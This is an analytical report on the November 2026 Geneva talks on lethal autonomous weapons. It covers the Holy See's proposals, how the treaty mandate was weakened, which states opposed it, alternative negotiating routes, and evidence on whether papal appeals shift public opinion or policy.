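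Diplomats faced this problem at The Hague in 1899, when they discussed banning the dropping of explosives from balloons. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, accepted that balloons were too inaccurate to use as weapons at the time, but he argued that later aircraft might strike precisely and shorten wars. Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument for robots. Crozier therefore wanted the ban to last only five years. Delegates accepted the time limit, and the ban expired. Several major powers did not sign its renewal in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya from an aeroplane.

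Crozier was partly right, since some modern bombs are precise enough to hit one building. But before bombing became that precise, aircraft destroyed whole cities, and people who had wanted to wait for better knowledge got it from that bombing.

Collingridge's dilemma also counts against waiting. Armies that buy autonomous weapons will write battle plans around them, and companies will come to depend on the contracts. A government that waits ten years to make a rule may understand the weapons much better but have far less chance of getting anyone to agree to limit them.

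Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a bad early rule by regulating what a weapon may do instead of how its software works. A rule that a person must choose each human target would still apply if weapons began using a different kind of AI, while a rule about a particular kind of program might not.

Expiry dates are risky because a ban can lapse just when armies begin to want the weapon, as the balloon ban shows. States could instead review a ban every five years and keep it in force until they agreed to change it. A government that believed its robots would spare more civilians than its soldiers do would then have to provide evidence before using them.

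## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, August to November 2026

In the August announcement, Leo asked the international community for "shared agreements" to safeguard human responsibility. Governments had their first good chance to respond three months later, when CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most wanted to negotiate one, but after five days of talks and an all-night session, they agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be a treaty.

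### How one country can block the CCW

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a short framework treaty with five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A country that joins has to accept only two of the protocols, so a new one on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that chose to accept it.

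Adopting a protocol in the first place is much harder, because the parties decide by consensus rather than by vote. The president of the meeting proposes a text, and it passes if no party objects. Countries don't have to support the text, but getting so many governments to tolerate it is still difficult. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of not objecting, the text would pass only about 28% of the time.

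The rule also covers procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference and threw the meeting into disarray.

Every party has a veto, including the Holy See, which joined the CCW in 1997. But a veto is mainly useful to a country that would be content with no agreement. Supporters of a treaty preferred a weak result to nothing, because the mandate of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons was ending and the talks might have stopped. A government that wanted no new rules could reject one draft after another and wait for a weaker one.

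The main argument for accepting these difficulties is that the CCW's members include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. The Dutch mission in Geneva makes this point in a statement on the government site Netherlands and You. But the CCW has not banned a weapon since its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its 2003 protocol on leftover explosives is mostly about clearing them up.

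### The August appeal and the September report

Two weeks after the Vatican announced its theme, UN head António Guterres and ICRC head Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for a binding instrument. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported the appeal on 25 August. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people on their own. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes their statement at length. They argued that the gap between weapons technology and the law was widening faster than before, and that armies were designing weapons that "make it easier to wage war", which Leo also predicts.

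In 2023 the two had urged states to finish a treaty by 2026. With four months of 2026 left, they asked for less, urging states to decide to start negotiating one and calling the November conference "the clearest path available".

In June, the ICRC (2026) had set out a plan for the expert group to strengthen its draft, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to restate the urgency, and the November conference to launch negotiations on a protocol. The expert group had worked since 2017. Since 2023 its task had been to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and its chair kept a "rolling text", a draft that changed after each session. The draft would ban weapons that no army could use lawfully and limit the rest.

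Support for this draft had grown by 2025. That September, Brazil told the group that 42 states were ready to negotiate based on it, according to *CCW Report*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organization that monitors the talks. Two months later, a working paper from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 supporters, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. The ICRC (2025) agreed that the draft was ready and asked for negotiations as soon as possible in 2026.

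The experts adopted their final report on 3 September 2026. Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls it "heavily watered-down" and says the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text. The Holy See was more positive and treated the report as a body of knowledge that states could now turn into rules. Both views can be right, because the group works by consensus. Its report could contain only what the United States and Russia would accept, but that made it harder for either country to reject the report in November.

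### What the Holy See proposed

The Holy See's position paper is dated 19 November, the fourth day of the conference. By that evening, opponents had already offered alternatives to most of the main treaty proposal, so the paper probably had little influence on the result. It is more useful as evidence of what the Vatican thinks a shared agreement should contain.

The Holy See wanted a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The ban would cover weapons "that target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in English in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. While states negotiated, the Holy See wanted a moratorium on the development and use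 of all lethal autonomous weapons, including those a treaty might later allow.

The ban on targeting human beings matches what the UN and the ICRC want. They also want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, but the Holy See's wording would have a different effect. For example, an army might have a drone that hunts military trucks by itself on a road that farmers also use. Thorough testing has shown that it will hit a farmer's truck about once in 200 attacks. Its effects are fairly predictable, and the attacks might pass the proportionality test. The Holy See would apparently ban the drone, since an army that used it 1,000 times should expect to hit about five farmers' trucks. But if "use" means a single attack, the army could say each time that it expects no casualties.

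An autonomous weapon designed to attack tanks is harder to classify, because it does not target human beings as such, yet the death of the crew would not be an accident. Read literally, the sentence would put such a weapon in the regulated group. That would conflict with the encyclical's rule on lethal decisions, since the machine decides to attack a vehicle with people inside. The Vatican presumably counts the crew as human targets, but a treaty would have to be explicit about this, because armies want autonomous weapons for attacking vehicles at least as much as people on foot.

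Much of the reasoning comes from the encyclical, including the claim that moral judgement is more than calculation. The Holy See adds that applying distinction and proportionality takes irreplaceable human virtues. This argument is more convincing for proportionality, which requires someone to weigh lives against a military gain, than for distinction, since telling a tank from a bus depends partly on recognising shapes. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, also reports the argument that peace and reconstruction after a war depend partly on how the two sides fought it.

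The paper also contains a practical warning that "unforeseen interactions" between the algorithms of opposing sides could cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, two armies might each put automatic guns along a border and set them to return fire. If a faulty sensor makes one gun fire, the other side's guns fire back, and within seconds both armies are shooting before any officer knows why. Each side could test its own system carefully and still miss the problem, because it arises only when the two systems interact. This should worry the military powers more than anything else in the paper, because even a general with no interest in the Church's view of conscience doesn't want a war to start by mistake.

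The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI, which goes well beyond anything the CCW could set up. InfoVaticana notes that the Holy See stayed out of the dispute over just war theory. That was sensible, because governments that disagree about when a country may fight can still agree on who must make the decision to kill.

The paper's final appeal closely follows the August press release. Payne reports that the Holy See described serving peace as actively promoting international agreements that can safeguard human dignity and responsibility. In Geneva, the Holy See made clearer that it had a legally binding treaty in mind.

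### How the treaty became "an instrument"

Supporters of a binding protocol came to Geneva with a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this group.

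Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77% of its members, and a two-thirds vote of the full membership would have needed only 86. The coalition wants a treaty and did the counting itself, but the Swiss news site swissinfo also reported nearly 100 supporters, and the Guardian more than 100. States that favour a binding instrument in a speech may still object to a particular rule about their own drones.

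Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. The table follows the main versions.

| When | Proposed task | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Agreement that there would be negotiations, or a protocol |
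| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | A firm commitment to new rules |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", presumably a protocol | Certainty that the result would be a protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
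| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise of binding rules |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and any promise to prohibit or restrict anything |

On Thursday, the disputed words went into square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text not yet agreed. One alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the expert group's old mandate, so accepting it would have changed little. The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday, puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it. The wording briefly went back to "protocol" before supporters made further concessions.

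Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" probably did the most damage. An instrument can be a treaty, but it can also be a declaration or a list of good practices. The 2:00 version at least required the instrument to include prohibitions, though these might be only political promises. By 3:30, that requirement had also been removed.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than it may seem, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted the convention. But unlike that committee, which knew from the beginning that it was writing a convention, the diplomats in Geneva do not know what kind of document they are writing.

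The timetable changed little. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should take place "over the next two years", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). It would then end in late 2028, close to the date in the original proposal. Thöni also said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. He therefore still has in mind the two-level approach that the Holy See wanted, although the wording that would have guaranteed it has been removed.

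The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Bot Mutiny said the talks had collapsed. Both exaggerate. There has been some progress, because states had previously asked experts to draft elements of an instrument and have now asked for the instrument itself. But they will have to agree on its contents by consensus, and a later CCW meeting could then face another dispute over whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Measured against Leo's appeal, states have agreed only to keep seeking an agreement.

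### Who blocked the treaty

Accounts differ on who was to blame, partly because much of the bargaining was private. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", but the headline also blames the United States. The swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes lists the United States among the countries that opposed a specific mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had filibustered, whereas the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Thöni said only that some countries had objected to "negotiate".

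These accounts are mostly consistent. Neither Russia nor the United States wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, and the majority weakened the text on Friday night in the hope of winning over both. In the last hours, only Russia was still objecting. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. It is less clear whether the Americans would have accepted "negotiate" if the Russians had. Because one objection is enough to block consensus, the Americans could appear flexible without having to decide.

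Other governments were divided. Bot Mutiny reports that China, Iran, Ukraine and other European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, while Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea resisted new binding law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. France and Germany had backed the 2025 working paper, but it called for negotiations on "an instrument", so they could support it without promising to accept a treaty. China's willingness may also mean less than it appears to, since its 2018 proposal for defining unacceptable autonomous weapons covered only weapons that humans could not switch off, which few armies would want.

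### The opponents' reasons

Some opponents of a new treaty argued that international humanitarian law is already sufficient. Armies that use autonomous weapons already have duties of distinction and precaution. A new treaty might merely repeat these duties, or restate them badly and create legal disputes over the two versions.

Supporters reply that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems. They are right about the problem that matters most to Leo, which is a weapon choosing its own victims. Existing law might permit such a weapon if it hit only enemy soldiers, so forbidding it would require a new rule. The argument from existing law is fairly strong for a government that objects only to weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately, because it has less need of a new rule.

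The argument fits less well with what happened on Friday. The majority offered a text that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law. A country that thinks the law is good enough should have had little trouble accepting this, but the text was still refused. A defender of the refusal could say that codifying a law always changes it a bit. If the law requires "feasible precautions" and a protocol defines these to include ten minutes of human review, an army has a new duty whatever the drafters call it. But leaving the law vague will hardly settle disagreements between states about what it requires.

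The military powers also believe these weapons could be useful, and even humane. In Human Rights Watch (2019), campaigners complained that the year before, the United States had submitted a paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of such technology and Russia had submitted one on its military uses. Like Ronald Arkin, the American officials thought better machines could spare civilians. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, answers that talk of "acceptable risk" can hide what an army is deciding, and that the person who authorises the killing never has to face it. That reply will persuade people who already accept Leo's view of killing, but probably few others.

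The American side proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008. But its supporters had left the CCW and negotiated without the United States, Russia or China, so the example shows only how fast willing governments can work.

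Meanwhile, armies kept using the technology. Brazil's delegate told the conference on Wednesday that autonomous weapons were "not weapons of the future". The same day, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control. A week earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

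A protocol on autonomous weapons would not have covered everything these groups worry about. If a person approves each target, the software is a targeting support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to media reports cited by the Guardian, the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Six analysts could keep up with that rate if they spent 20 seconds on each target, while spending ten minutes on each would take 167 analysts. Even a ban on every autonomous weapon could therefore allow an army to review each target for only 20 seconds.

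### Other routes to a treaty

Løvold thinks states that are serious about protecting people will now have to look outside the CCW. The one real attraction of staying in Geneva for two more years is that any rule agreed there would have the consent of the countries most able to build these weapons. But Russia will still have its veto in 2028, and its delegates may have the same instructions. If the instrument turns out to be a nonbinding declaration, supporters will have lost two years.

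A majority in the UN General Assembly can start negotiations over the objections of a few countries. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 at a UN conference where adoption required consensus, the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote the following week. Every UN member could take part in negotiations started by the Assembly, including the 60 or more that do not belong to the CCW. That would address a complaint from Geneva, where the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair on the last day over the exclusion of several nonmember countries. The Holy See cannot vote in the Assembly, but it took part in the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty and joined the treaty on the day it opened for signature.

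However, a vote does not make any country join a treaty. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them. Russia abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and has not joined it.

The landmine ban is the model for negotiating outside the UN. In May 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing countries to write their own ban, which they signed in December 1997 and which entered into force in 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the trade in mines shrank sharply, and several countries that stayed outside the treaty stopped exporting them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly make them disreputable and make parts for them harder to buy from the countries that signed.

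The landmine treaty looks weaker as a model than it did a few years ago. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left it because they fear an attack by Russia, which was never bound by it. In October 2025, the Holy See (2025) called the withdrawals a "grave concern" and said it felt the same about weapons that operate without meaningful human control. If countries near Russia would not keep to a ban on mines, a technology more than a century old, they would find it even harder to give up drones that can find their own targets while Russia keeps them.

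The General Assembly therefore looks like the most promising next step, because supporters could begin writing binding rules there without shutting out the military powers. They could also keep working through the CCW in Geneva in 2027. Russia might become more cooperative at the CCW if it expected other countries to write a treaty without it, although the same prospect did not bring it into the landmine ban.

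## The pope's later appeals and what such appeals have changed

Leo made his most specific appeal after the August announcement seventeen days before the Geneva conference opened, when he publicly encouraged governments to take steps towards banning autonomous weapons. The conference ended without governments promising any ban. Popes have made many such appeals, and there is some evidence of what happened after a few of them.

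### What Leo said between September and December

In September Leo told an audience at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that new technologies must not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice". Silverman reports that Leo also saw a paradox in a society that readily credits computers with intelligence but struggles to recognise human dignity.

On 27 October Leo sent a video message to a meeting in Assisi, forty years after John Paul II first gathered leaders of the world's religions there to pray for peace. The organisers had hoped Leo would attend in person. Three weeks earlier they announced that he would launch a new peace appeal there with 80 religious representatives, and they expected about 380 guests from 53 countries, according to Kathpress' *Papst verkündet neuen Friedensappell der Weltreligionen in Assisi*.

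*Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants* (Leo XIV, 2026) is mostly about religion and war, and it adds little to what the encyclical says about AI. Leo said that nobody can wage war in God's name and that "only peace is holy". He also quoted the Catechism's remark that many people see stockpiling weapons as a way to deter enemies. The Catechism expresses "strong moral reservations" about this practice. Leo was harsher, calling it a betrayal of the memory of the twentieth century's dead. His message does not settle the debate over just war theory, because a government can believe its war is just without believing it is holy.

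Three days later he gave a much more detailed speech to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he made five points, mostly with references to the encyclical, and some of what he added to it is important.

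Leo began by saying that the future of AI depends on human choices, and that people must reject some uses of it. He valued a reliable system above an "exceptionally powerful" one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes closer to Häggström's and Transformer's worry about AI escaping human control, though Leo was talking about powerful systems in general, not superintelligence.

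His second point was that machines are tools, not persons. The encyclical already says that AI systems have no experiences, and Leo now used this to argue against giving them rights or legal personhood. He feared that people harmed by AI would have to confront "a faceless entity". If the law treated a hospital's diagnostic program as a person, a patient it harmed might have to sue the program, which has no money, instead of the hospital or the program's maker. Supporters of legal personhood could reply that companies are legal persons too, and that this gives people someone to sue. Suing a program would help them only if it had to hold assets or insurance. Leo's argument about liability also does not address the worry Christopher Olah raised at the encyclical's launch, that nobody knows what AI models are.

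Leo's third point, on weapons, was that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". The Italian word for "oversight" is *controllo*, which can mean either checking something or controlling it, so the Italian could support a stricter standard than the English. Even in English, "informed" is a useful addition to the encyclical's rule on lethal decisions, because a 20-second check of a name does not meet that standard.

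Leo gave two examples of people whom a system might reduce to data: a person in a border control database and, in the Italian text, someone on a list of suspects. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the second list as a target list. If Leo meant suspects, his standard covers much ordinary policing as well as war, because police forces also keep lists of suspects.

In October he said that AI must be "disarmed" to keep certain decisions in human hands. This reason is narrower than the one in paragraph 110 of the encyclical, which was to end a race, and it suited a speech given shortly before a weapons conference. He then encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". This was more specific than the August press release, but he was requesting much less than the immediate moratorium that his own diplomats wanted,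 and a government that accepted the weak mandate in Geneva could say it had taken such a step.

His fourth point was that the benefits of AI should reach the people who need them most. This conflicts slightly with his wish to slow the spread of AI.

Leo's last point, which he called "perhaps" the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions that can apply them, especially international ones. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) leaves out the "perhaps", but he clearly gave the point great weight.

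This partly answers critics who found the encyclical too vague, but Leo did not name an institution or explain how it would get its powers. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can check nuclear material only in countries that have agreed to let them in. An AI agency would have the same problem with the United States and China.

On 2 December, eleven days after the Geneva conference ended, Leo received the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, which was separate from July's assembly on AI and nuclear war and had the theme "AI Journey for Peace". His address, *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (Leo XIV, 2026), is short and gentle. He quoted paragraph 100 of the encyclical, which describes AI as a valuable aid that requires attention, and asked the laureates to extend their work for peace to the responsible development and use of AI. He did not mention autonomous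 weapons or the Geneva conference.

Some of his audience were much more alarmed. The day before, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1910, had listed AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as an immediate threat to human existence. According to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'*, Gerson cited some experts' estimate of up to a 20% risk of AI destroying humanity. He called *Magnifica humanitas* "perhaps the most valuable warning".

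### The message for 1 January 2027

The Vatican had not published the 2027 World Day of Peace message by 5 December 2026. Popes usually date the message 8 December, and the Vatican releases it a few days later. It came out on 14 December in 2023 and 12 December in 2024, and the Holy See Press Office presented it on 18 December in 2025.

Leo's autumn speeches are a poor guide to what he will ask for in the 2027 World Day of Peace message. In October he asked for a ban on a type of weapon and for new international institutions, but he asked for neither five weeks later when he spoke to people who had given much of their lives to peace.

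### How the climate encyclical affected opinion

The best evidence on whether a pope can change people's minds comes from *Laudato si'*, Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment. Francis took a clear position on a subject that already divided Americans by party. Before it came out, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed in climate change and humans' role in it, according to The Hill's *Pope's climate message failed to sway Catholic conservatives*.

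*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used two national telephone surveys of Americans, with extra Catholics in the sample. The first reached 1,381 people a week before the encyclical was published, and the second reached another 1,374 two weeks after. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. The researchers concluded that conservative Catholics' political identity outweighed their deference to the pope. Their institute titled its summary *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* (Annenberg Public Policy Center).

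The comparison alone can't show that Francis put conservatives off, because people who follow politics closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical and also tend to have more partisan views. Suppose half of a group of conservatives follow politics closely, and that 20% of this half worry about the climate and 80% hear about the encyclical. Of the other half, 40% worry and 20% hear about it. Then 24% of the conservatives who have heard of the encyclical worry about the climate, compared with 36% of those who haven't, even though the encyclical has changed nobody's mind.

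A later paper from the same institute used a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. It found that people accepted or rejected Francis's message largely according to how credible they thought he was, and that liberal views raised his credibility while conservative views lowered it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017). Many people seem to have judged the pope by his position on the climate, although he had hoped his position would influence their views on it.

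*The Francis Effect* (2015), a study by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found more change in opinion. The researchers surveyed Americans in the spring, before the encyclical, and again in the autumn, after Francis had visited the United States. Between the surveys, the share worried about global warming rose by 8 percentage points among all Americans and by 11 among Catholics. In the autumn, 17% of Americans and 35% of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views.

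These results are encouraging but need some caution. People are not very good at knowing what changed their minds, and a Catholic asked whether the pope did may say yes to be polite. Other events also happened between the two surveys, including the preparations for the Paris climate conference, and we can't know how opinion would have changed if Francis had stayed silent. On the other hand, Li and colleagues interviewed people only two weeks after publication, which may have been too early to catch the effect of the visit.

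An experiment avoided some of these problems by choosing at random who was reminded of the pope. In May 2016, Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues showed half of 1,212 American adults a photo of Francis and asked how familiar they were with him. People who had seen the photo were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and the shift was particularly strong among Republicans, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*. This result is surprising next to the surveys but compatible with them, because someone can see climate change as a moral issue and still doubt the science or oppose a tax on petrol. The experiment measured answers just after people had seen the photo, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

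*Laudato si'* probably made some Americans think harder about climate change but did little to bring the two parties together. Average poll results can hide an appeal's political effect. If an appeal raises concern by 6 points among liberals and lowers it by 6 points among an equal number of conservatives, a poll of both groups together will show no change. But a senator who depends on conservative voters will have less reason to act.

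Any effect on policy is even harder to find. Francis hoped to influence the Paris climate agreement, and published the encyclical six months before governments adopted it. But the United States and China had announced their main climate targets in November 2014, seven months before the encyclical came out, so at least those targets did not depend on it.

### Early evidence on *Magnifica humanitas*

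The evidence about *Magnifica humanitas* is much thinner so far. The Yale and George Mason report came out five months after *Laudato si'*, Li and colleagues' paper after sixteen months, and the panel study after about two years, so careful research on the newer encyclical may take a while. Most of the reactions so far are praise. Besides Gerson, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, commended the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*). Tegmark was worried about AI long before Leo became pope, so his praise does not show that Leo has persuaded anyone.

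The timing of events also does little to show whether Leo's appeals changed anything. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Leo may have influenced him, but researchers inside the industry were also issuing warnings at the time. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Silverman reports.

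A good test would randomly assign people to read Leo's case against autonomous weapons with or without his name, then ask whether they support a ban. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. To find out whether Catholic Republicans react differently, they would need about that many Catholic Republicans in each group, which helps explain why evidence about them is so often uncertain.

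### The landmine and nuclear ban treaties

The Holy See has taken part in two treaties that banned weapons over the objections of major powers, but its participation is much easier to document than its influence.

John Paul II called for an end to landmines in the 1990s. His support may have reassured some Catholic governments, but there would very probably have been a treaty banning mines without it. The Canadian government started the negotiations, and campaigners and the ICRC had spent years collecting evidence of what mines do to people. The Nobel committee gave its 1997 peace prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams. The Holy See signed the treaty in December 1997 and ratified it the following February, among the first to do so.

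The Holy See did more for the nuclear ban treaty. It circulated a paper arguing for nuclear abolition at a 2014 conference in Vienna, and Francis wrote to the treaty's negotiators in March 2017 to encourage them. That July, the Holy See was one of the 122 participants that voted to adopt the treaty. The Holy See helped make the treaty, but this does not show that any other government changed its position because of the pope.

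A rough comparison of largely Catholic countries suggests that papal teaching does not often decide whether a country joins the nuclear ban. In the following cases, a country's allies and enemies predict its choices better than its religion does. Austria, Ireland and Malta joined the ban, while Italy, Spain, Portugal and Poland did not. The latter four belong to NATO, which relies partly on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and no NATO member has joined. Poland and Lithuania, both largely Catholic, are also among the countries that have left the landmine treaty.

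Popes have had clearer effects as mediators. In December 1978, Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands near Cape Horn. John Paul II sent a cardinal, both governments accepted his mediation, and they signed a peace treaty in 1984. In 2014, Barack Obama publicly thanked Francis for helping the United States and Cuba restore relations. Francis had written to both presidents, and the Vatican had hosted their negotiators. In both cases, each government wanted to settle the dispute and trusted the pope to help. In March 2003, John Paul II sent a cardinal to talk George W. Bush out of invading Iraq, but Bush had largely made up his mind, and the invasion began about two weeks later. The Russian delegates in Geneva seem closer to Bush's position than to Argentina's.

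### From climate opinion to weapons policy

The climate surveys give some indication of how Americans might respond to Leo, but very little of what governments will do with their weapons. Public opinion does not seem to be the main obstacle to a ban. In an Ipsos survey that campaigners commissioned in 2018, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, including majorities in the United States and Russia. Eight years later, those two governments were the main opponents of a binding treaty. Persuading another 5% of the public would probably not have changed the result.

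People can also see some of what their government does about the climate, such as a new fuel tax or a closed coal plant. They rarely find out how much time a military officer had to check a target, so even voters who fully agreed with the encyclical would struggle to punish a government for ignoring it.

Political identity probably also affects how people respond to the pope on military AI, at least in the United States. Leo has quarrelled openly with the Trump administration about Iran, so a conservative Catholic who supports the president may discount his views on military AI as well. But most people have thought much less about autonomous weapons than about climate change, and may have fewer fixed opinions about them. Schuldt's experiment suggests that a pope can still get Republicans to see the moral side of an issue, and this might be easier before their party has taken a firm position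 on it.

Among the leading military powers, a pope has the best chance of influencing policy through public opinion in the United States. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, as are several of the country's most powerful politicians, including the vice president. Russia's main church is Orthodox and does not recognise the pope's authority. China has no formal diplomatic relations with the Holy See, so there is no papal ambassador in Beijing to deliver the peace message.
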